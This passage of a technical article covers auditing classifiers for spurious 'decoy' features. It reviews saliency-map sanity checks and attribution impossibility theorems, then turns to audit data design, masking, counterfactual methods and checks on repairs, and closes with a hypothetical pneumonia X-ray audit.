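Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline. With the multiplication, the object stayed visible in the maps as they randomised Inception's layers. Without it, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original map was about half as high.

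When Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested BERT, trained to classify film-review sentences, both versions changed as soon as they randomised the first layer, and the typical cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero. They give two reasons. A word's embedding has no visible structure like a picture's, so multiplying by it does not leave a recognisable pattern. Summing the scores across an embedding to get one score per token also let positive and negative scores partly cancel. Their averages cover only ten inputs, but the contrast with images is large.

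The cancelling makes the scores more sensitive to the weights but no better at finding decoys. When Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in BERT's training data, the length of the gradient vector, which avoids the cancelling, identified those tokens far more reliably than Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros.

### Two repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the weight test. One, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise. It also randomises the network from the input upwards. Gradient maps then became clearly more similar to the originals, while those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only a little, from 0.38 to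 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps directly. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the map's complexity,

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative rise in complexity when all the weights become random:

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before.

A random network should produce a more disordered map, so a higher value is better. This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. It ranked random scores lower than the original test had, but not always last.

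Hedström and colleagues then tested how reliable the tests were, for instance by checking whether small disturbances changed their results. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but often by less than the variation between runs. No version scored above 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Every attribution method, including Guided Backpropagation, passed the yes-or-no test because its output changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomised.

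Efficient MPRT is particularly weak when images contain decoys, because it calculates a map's complexity from bins that record how many pixels have each score but not where those pixels are. If a bright spot moved from a hospital tag to the wrist without changing size or brightness, the map's complexity would stay the same.

### What passing means for a decoy

To detect a decoy, a method must give different results for a decoy model and a clean one on at least some inputs, so it must be sensitive to the model. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. But in practice, failing a particular version of the test is not conclusive, because the correct map for that task may not change under randomisation.

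Passing a randomisation test is even weaker evidence about whether a method detects the decoy. Suppose a method seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and gave each pixel a random score. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the method would pass, but no map would contain useful information about the decoy.

The randomisation tests also compare networks that differ in almost everything they have learned, but a decoy model and a clean one may both recognise the bones of the hand and differ only in how they treat a tag. The gradient passed the 2018 tests, yet in the hand X-ray study its maps of tagged images hardly distinguished clean from decoy models.

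### A theorem about complete and linear methods

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a limit for methods with two properties that people often regard as strengths. Let φⱼ be the attribution of feature j. The baseline can be a single input, such as a black image, or a whole dataset.

- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the average output over the baseline.
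- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then φⱼ is the attribution that feature j would receive from fⱼ alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. If a model is such a sum, these properties imply that φⱼ must equal fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

The theorem concerns someone who sees the attributions for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about a suspected spurious feature:

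- **Null hypothesis:** changing the feature by up to δ does not change the output.
- **Alternative:** some change of that size moves the output by at least ε.

The test's specificity is its lowest probability of accepting the null hypothesis over all the models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis over all the models for which the alternative is true. The theorem states that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its attributions,

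specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1 without looking at the model, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes considered. It also requires the class of models to include functions that behave in either way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks can represent such functions.

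For example, suppose the output f depends only on a tag's brightness, t, which is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. The tag's attribution must then be f(1) − f(0).

| Output as t rises from 0 to 1 | Attribution of the tag | Largest change in output if the tag dims by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises to 1 at t = 0.8, then falls back to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises to 1 at t = 0.8, then stays there | 1 | 0 |
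| Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

An insensitive model and a sensitive one can both have an attribution of 0, or both have an attribution of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always construct such a pair. Given the shared attribution, a rule that rejects the null hypothesis of insensitivity with probability h is right with probability 1 − h for the insensitive model and h for the sensitive one, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

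### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions could still be informative for the networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions identified the features that affected the output most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, so they provide little evidence about decoys such as hospital tags, which cover many pixels.

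The models that cause trouble are far from linear. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) assume a slightly stronger form of linearity and require unused features to score zero. They prove that any complete method of this kind equals gradient times input plus a remainder. If the attributions change smoothly with the model, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. All such methods then give similar attributions, so switching between them would not help much.

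The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer the question perfectly if the change in the feature is small enough. But an auditor usually wants to know what happens when the tag disappears. In the table of brightness functions, the third model's output does not change when the tag dims slightly, but it falls from 1 to 0 when the tag turns black. The model's gradient is zero, whereas the attribution of 1 gives the effect of removal exactly. The theorem does not cover this case, because removing the tag takes its brightness all the way to the baseline.

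The theorem also does not apply to running the model on altered inputs. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, trying n random changes of up to δ gives a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. That many are needed to rule out every possible reaction to those pixels, but an auditor who only wants to know whether removing the tag matters needs two runs per image, one with the tag and one without.

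### "Either is enough" and "both are needed"

Attributions can also be ambiguous about the effect of removing a feature completely if the features interact. Suppose the intended feature and the decoy are both 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. One model, like the earlier Model C, outputs 1 if either feature is present. The other outputs 1 only if both are present.

| Input (intended feature, decoy) | Either is enough | Both are needed |
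|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

To calculate the Shapley values for (1, 1), add the features in each order and record how much each one raises the output.

| Order | Either is enough: intended, decoy | Both are needed: intended, decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Decoy first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

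The attributions are the same for both models and add up to 1, as completeness requires. But removing the decoy changes the input to (1, 0), for which the first model still outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

Integrated Gradients has the same problem. If we write the models as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and x₁x₂, where x₂ is the decoy, their derivatives with respect to the decoy are 1 − x₁ and x₁. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ rises evenly from 0 to 1, so both derivatives average ½. By symmetry, the intended feature also gets ½ in both models.

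Removing one feature at a time does distinguish the models. If either feature is enough, removing just the intended feature or just the decoy changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0, so the scores are (0, 0). If both are needed, each removal changes the output by 1 − 0 = 1, so the scores are (1, 1). For each model, the gradient at (1, 1) gives the same scores as removal.

But the scores of (0, 0) suggest that the first model uses neither feature, although removing both lowers its output from 1 to 0. No pair of scores can describe all three removals correctly, because each feature would have to score 0 and the two scores would have to add up to 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves more generally that none of the methods it covers can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features, unless the model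 behaves linearly.

Adding the decoy to a negative example shows that the first model depends on it, which removing the decoy did not show. The input changes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which raises the first model's output from 0 to 1 but leaves the second's at 0. If the decoy is a hospital tag, the first model diagnoses healthy patients as ill when their X-rays have the tag, and the second misses ill patients whose X-rays lack it.

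The Shapley values also distinguish the models on inputs with only one of the features. For the input (0, 1), the values are (0, 1) if either feature is enough and (0, 0) if both are needed. But with a class-wide decoy, the training data contain no such inputs.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that, when features are strongly correlated, no single ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. The core of the proof is that if two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, no single ranking can be right for both. A computer has checked each step of the proof using the language Lean.

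A class-wide decoy is an extreme case because it can be perfectly correlated with the intended feature. In the earlier two-feature example, a faithful ranking should put the intended feature first for Model A and the decoy first for Model B.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but produces ties between interchangeable features. Averaging would be a mistake in an audit for decoys. On a marked positive example, the marginal SHAP values of Models A and B are (½, 0) and (0, ½). Their average, (¼, ¼), hides that one of the models relies entirely on the decoy.

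## Choosing the data for an audit

An auditor needs inputs on which models that rely on the spurious feature and models that don't make different predictions. For example, if every ill patient's X-ray in the training data has a hospital tag, the auditor needs an ill patient's X-ray without the tag. Without such inputs, the auditor has to rely entirely on attribution maps.

### Cross the classes with the decoy

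An audit set should contain inputs of every class, both with and without the spurious feature. For a disease and a hospital tag, this gives four groups. The training data lacks two of them, ill patients without the tag and healthy patients with it. The auditor needs both groups, because Model C, which predicts disease when either feature is present, fails only on healthy patients with the tag, while a model that predicts disease only when both features are present fails only on ill patients without it.

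Bacha and George trained networks that behaved like Model C. The networks classified images of dogs, ships and cars, and between 0 and 100% of the dog images used for training had a coloured patch in one corner. As this share rose, the networks soon began to misclassify ships with a patch as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without a patch until nearly all the dog images used for training had one. Over much of that range, an auditor who tested only dogs without patches would have found little wrong.

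The four groups should count equally, however many inputs each contains. Average group accuracy is the plain mean of the four accuracies, so a model that uses only the decoy scores 50%. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) uses a balanced test set, with a quarter of the photographs in each combination of blond hair and copyright tag. Classifiers trained on data where the tag followed the hair colour were almost perfect on their own validation data, so those results could not reveal that the classifiers relied on the tag.

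Some decoys, such as a negation in a sentence, are hard to add or remove without changing anything else. The auditor can then compare different inputs, as Ravuru and Srivastava do when they screen patterns in text. For a pattern that predicts label y, they calculate

P(the model answers y, given that the pattern is present and the true label is not y)

and test whether it is higher than the rate of y answers in a control group without the pattern. If a model calls 40% of marked healthy patients ill, but only 5% of unmarked ones, it probably uses the mark. This is weaker evidence than a paired-input test, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

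### Explain marked inputs for the class that the decoy predicts

Most attribution maps can only highlight what is in the input. In another experiment, Bacha and George fine-tuned a pretrained network to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep training images. The test images had no squares, and the network often misclassified sheep as cows. For one misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal. Someone who saw that map might conclude that the network had relied on the right part of the image and that this sheep was hard to classify, when the actual problem was the missing square.

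Attribution to the training images did reveal the square. Bacha and George ranked those images by

S = cos(∇ℓ(test image), ∇ℓ(training image)),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. S is high if a small training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and a map of how S depended on their pixels highlighted the square.

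Grad-CAM might also have highlighted the square if the researchers had given it a marked image of a sheep, so the experiment is better evidence about the choice of inputs than about the two methods. Attribution to training images is most useful when an auditor has the training data but doesn't know which features to look for in new images.

A map of the wrong class's score can also miss a decoy. The square is evidence for "sheep", so in a map of the "cow" score it could appear only as negative evidence, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. An auditor who doesn't know which class has a decoy should map each class's score on images of that class from the training source. Signed maps of the other classes' scores can help when the absence of a mark counts as evidence. Anyone who evaluates such maps should count the whole joint effective region, including places where a mark could have been.

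### Add data from other sources

Held-out data from the training source contain no examples of the class without the shared spurious feature. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading such data can be. Won and colleagues used MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients at one university hospital to train networks to decide whether a slice of a scan contained a tumour. The hospital had recorded over 100 features of the patients, scanners and images. For several of these features, Won and colleagues built training and validation sets in which all the tumour slices had one value and all the other slices had another. The test slices came from randomly chosen patients. Won and colleagues also built versions of the dataset without a planted spurious feature.

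The table gives the accuracy of one type of network, a ResNet-50.

| Feature that matched the label in training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (three versions of different sizes) | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Magnetic field strength of the scanner | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Vertical orientation of the image | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Patient's ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopausal status | 0.85 | 0.71 |
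| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Someone who chose a network by its validation accuracy would have picked one of the two that were close to guessing on the test slices. Won and colleagues repeated those two experiments ten times with different patients and got much the same result. The "other source" here was another selection of patients from the same hospital, with both scanner types in both classes.

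Every feature matched the labels perfectly in training, but only two of them badly harmed the network. Ethnicity is probably harder to detect in a slice of breast tissue than a tumour is, whereas orientation is much easier. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) supports the idea that networks favour decoys that are simpler than the intended feature. It analyses a small network meant to learn whether exactly one of two features is present, with a decoy that follows a simpler, linear rule. It proves that the decoy always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. An auditor can't assume the same of a decoy that is harder to learn than the intended feature, so a perfect correlation in the data is a reason to test the model but doesn't show that the model relies on the decoy.

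### Edit the inputs and compare with a clean model

After an attribution map highlights a suspicious feature, the auditor should run a paired-input test that adds the feature to images of other classes and removes it from images of its own class. Because any edit can change a network's output, the auditor should also make control edits of the same size elsewhere in the image, like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays. The auditor should compare the model's scores as well as its predicted classes.

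Explaining a clean model on the same inputs shows how strongly the method highlights the feature when the model does not use it. An auditor who suspects a tag can often train such a model from the original data by putting the same blank rectangle over that corner of every image, printing the tag on a random half of each class and retraining. The rectangle has to go on every image because covering only the tags would make the cover a new class-wide decoy. A paired-input test should then confirm that the new model ignores the tag. If retraining is impossible, reference models from elsewhere can provide a rougher comparison.

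Researchers testing an attribution method rather than a particular model also need a range of decoys. On the bird photographs, a test with only watermarks would have missed SHAP's trouble with blurring. The scanner's field strength in SpurBreast would be a particularly hard test, because it affects the whole image and people can't see the difference. Some participants should receive no hint that there is a decoy, since a warning changed how people rated the models in the dog-breed study.

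### When every available example has the decoy

The hardest case is a class-wide decoy that nobody suspects, when no example of the class without the decoy is available. The auditor can't tell from the training data which feature is the intended one, so they need something more, such as new data, knowledge of where the intended feature is, or the ability to recognise that feature in an altered image.

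#### Outside data

Testing a network on data from another hospital checks for every decoy that does not predict the label there, including ones nobody has thought of. But performance can also fall for other reasons. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and tested them on another collection, ChestX-ray14. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), networks trained on complete X-rays had an AUC of 0.72 on ChestX-ray14, well below their results on PadChest.

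Networks trained on X-rays that showed only the lungs did even worse, with an AUC of 0.53, although they could not have learned to use a tag in the corner. They may have failed partly because they first saw complete X-rays in the test. A drop in performance on outside data is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that there is a decoy.

#### Masking the intended region

If a model still recognises a disease when the affected organ is covered, it must be using something else. Sourget and colleagues tested this on 93,203 PadChest X-rays. They removed either the lungs or everything else, using either computer-generated outlines of the lungs or a rectangle around them. A lung-shaped hole still reveals the lungs' size and outline. Removing the whole rectangle hides both, but also removes the heart.

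For effusion, the networks trained on complete X-rays had an AUC of 0.91 with everything inside the rectangle visible, 0.86 with the lungs missing, and 0.47, no better than guessing, with only the lungs visible. These networks clearly used information from outside the lung outlines, but some of it may have been legitimate, since an outline can cut off fluid at the edge of a lung.

Sourget and colleagues also trained networks on the masked X-rays. Even with the whole rectangle missing from both the training and test images, the AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image contains plenty of information about the diagnosis. Only masking a particular network's inputs can show whether that network uses this information.

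They also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to diagnose X-rays in which the lungs or the rectangle were missing. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease, including an enlarged heart that was still visible because only the lungs were missing. So a doctor would not recognise most of the remaining information as a sign of disease. SHAP maps suggested that some of it came from pacemakers, which the network used as a sign of an enlarged heart. In other X-rays, the maps highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason.

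The second dataset, photographs of the back of the eye, showed a limitation of masking. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle around the disc was removed. Networks that saw only the disc had an AUC of 0.78. These results are roughly what one would expect if there were no decoy. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0.

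The size of the optic disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the networks given only the disc may have learned a spurious feature inside the intended region, where masking cannot expose it. This is less direct evidence about networks given the whole eye, because the disc-only networks may have been responding to the size of the cut-out.

#### Generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered copy of an image that changes the classifier's answer. If the answer for a tissue sample changes from "tumour" to "healthy" while the tumour is still there, the classifier must have responded to something else. Whoever compares the two images needs to recognise a tumour but does not have to suspect a particular spurious feature. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that attribution methods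 can miss a classifier's sensitivity to an image's scale or colours, which counterfactuals can in principle show.

Their repair method is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which Delzer and Bender later tested. It adds pictures to the training data only if the intended feature has not changed, and it keeps their original labels. The researchers select the retrained version with the highest feedback accuracy, which is the share of new counterfactuals in which the intended feature did change.

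Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, tried this on tissue samples from Camelyon17 in which the hospital perfectly predicted whether there was a tumour. The training data contained no exceptions, but the 1,000 test samples were balanced over tumours and hospitals. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, z. The method then moves z along a direction v that ideally stands for one concept, such as the hospital's staining,

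z′ = z + δv,

and a generative network turns z′ back into an image. The step δ goes as far as the values found in real images allow.

The researchers measured how much of the gap to perfect accuracy the retraining closed:

gain = (average group accuracy after − before) / (1 − average group accuracy before).

The gain was 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points over four runs. With this gain, a classifier that started at 50% would reach 67.5%. Five other ways of generating the counterfactuals gave gains between −4% and 22%.

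An auditor might not do as well, because the researchers used a classifier trained on data without the decoy to judge the counterfactuals. Anyone with such data could test the suspect classifier directly. A pathologist could judge the counterfactuals instead, but judging every picture takes time. When the researchers themselves judged each direction once, the gain was about the same for simple artificial images but fell from 33% to 21% for photographs of faces. The method also uses outside data indirectly, because other researchers had trained the encoder and the image generator on other pathology images.

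The same system can search for unknown decoys. It approximates the classifier with a small number of directions from a public collection of 6,144, edits images along each one, and runs the real classifier on the edited images. It then ranks the directions by how often an edit changed the classifier's answer and also passed a check that the intended direction had moved. In one test, every fireboat in the training data had a water jet and no lifeboat did. The water jet ranked first, with 92 confirmed changes.

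The system found this class-wide decoy without a hint, but the test was favourable. The researchers had used the water-jet direction itself to select the training images, so the collection was certain to contain the decoy. The classifier also relied on the jet only a little, since it was 93.4% accurate on images without one. On an unaltered set of railway photographs, the system also found a previously unreported shortcut, in which the classifier treated a view down the tracks as a sign of a freight car.

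#### Which to try first

Outside data, if they exist, are the best place to start because one measurement covers many possible decoys. Masking takes little work when the intended feature has a known location, and it works best with a rectangular mask. Counterfactuals suit decoys that are spread over the whole image, but they take the most work and depend on the generator. If the generator cannot draw a tumour without one hospital's staining, every counterfactual will change both the tumour and the staining, and the judge will wrongly conclude that the classifier responded to the tumour.

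### Checking a repair

Attribution maps are a poor way to check whether retraining has stopped a model from relying on a decoy found in an audit, especially if the retraining used such maps. When Hesse and colleagues penalised attribution on a coloured patch, the patch mostly disappeared from the ordinary maps but still changed many of the network's predictions.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared several kinds of explanation-guided training. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the clothing. The spurious feature was a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the class in 50, 80 or 95% of the training images. One method penalised attributions that fell outside the clothing, and another rewarded attribution maps that matched its outline. A third added training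 images that showed only the clothing, without constraining the attributions.

The methods that acted on the attributions raised the clothing's share of the attribution by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on test images with randomly assigned decoys by at most 1.6 points. Training on clothing-only images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the attribution maps less. All the accuracy gains may be slightly too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on those same test images.

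They also measured reliance directly, with images that showed only the clothing or only the decoy:

preference for the clothing = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on the decoy alone.

Training on clothing-only images raised this preference most reliably, especially for patches and for backgrounds that were strongly correlated with the class. It was less effective against the colour cast, which also covered the clothing and so remained after the background was cut out.

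The maps improved most for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, probably because the training had used gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP showed weaker and less consistent improvements. An auditor examining maps of a repaired model should therefore choose a different type of method from the one used in the repair.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between maps and behaviour in networks trained to distinguish three types of tumour in brain scans. An extra training goal encouraged Grad-CAM maps to move with the image, so that flipping a scan would flip its map. With this goal, the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%, and the tumour's share of the attribution rose from 11% to 18%.

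On three tests of whether the highlighted pixels affected the networks' predictions, one result improved, one got worse and one did not change. For pituitary tumours, the networks were over 94% accurate although the tumour received only about 3 to 5% of the attribution. Earlier research had shown that models can predict the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour. The better maps don't show whether these networks had stopped using that information, and covering the tumour would be a more direct test.

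A repaired model should go through the same paired-input tests as the original, in all four groups and on inputs not used in the retraining. It also needs another test on outside data, in case it has switched to a different decoy. Its accuracy on data like the original training data may well fall, but this is not necessarily a bad sign, because using the decoy improves accuracy on those data.

### An example audit

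In this hypothetical audit, with invented numbers, a hospital wants to check a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and is 96.5% accurate on held-out data. Nobody has noticed that every pneumonia X-ray in the data came from one ward, whose machine prints a small tag in the corner, or that no healthy X-ray has the tag.

The auditor takes 100 pneumonia X-rays and 100 healthy ones from the held-out data, and 100 of each from another hospital. The network correctly classifies 97 of the held-out pneumonia X-rays but only 55 of those from the other hospital. The drop could be due to a decoy or to different equipment.

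The auditor then uses the version of SHAP that hides patches to map the "pneumonia" score on the 100 held-out pneumonia X-rays. The tag stands out in 83 of the maps, and a radiologist confirms that it has no medical meaning. The auditor erases the tag from the pneumonia X-rays and adds it to the healthy ones. Control edits of the same size elsewhere change at most two answers per hundred.

To get a clean model, the hospital covers the corner of every training X-ray with the same blank rectangle, prints the tag on a random half of the X-rays in each class, and retrains the network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

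| X-rays | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, with the tag | 97 | 88 |
| Pneumonia, tag erased | 61 | 87 |
| Healthy, without the tag | 96 | 90 |
| Healthy, tag added | 30 | 89 |
| Average group accuracy | 71 | 88.5 |

The edits proved that the original network relied heavily on the tag. Adding the tag to healthy patients' X-rays did even more damage than removing it from ill patients' X-rays. The tag hardly affects the retrained network, yet it still stands out in 41 of that network's 100 maps. A map from the original network was therefore only about twice as likely to highlight the tag as one from the retrained network. An auditor who had thought there was a 20% chance of a decoy should have raised that estimate to about 34% after seeing one map that highlighted the tag.

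The retrained network recognises 76 of the other hospital's 100 pneumonia cases, more than 55 but still well below 88. The auditor therefore covers a rectangle around the lungs in the held-out X-rays, along with the corner where the tag was. The network's AUC should fall to about 0.5, but it is 0.71. The radiologist looks at what is left of the images and notices that patients on the pneumonia ward were lying down, which changes the position of their shoulders. The auditor advises the hospital not to use the network until it has collected X-rays of healthy patients lying down and of pneumonia patients standing up, and has retrained and retested the network.
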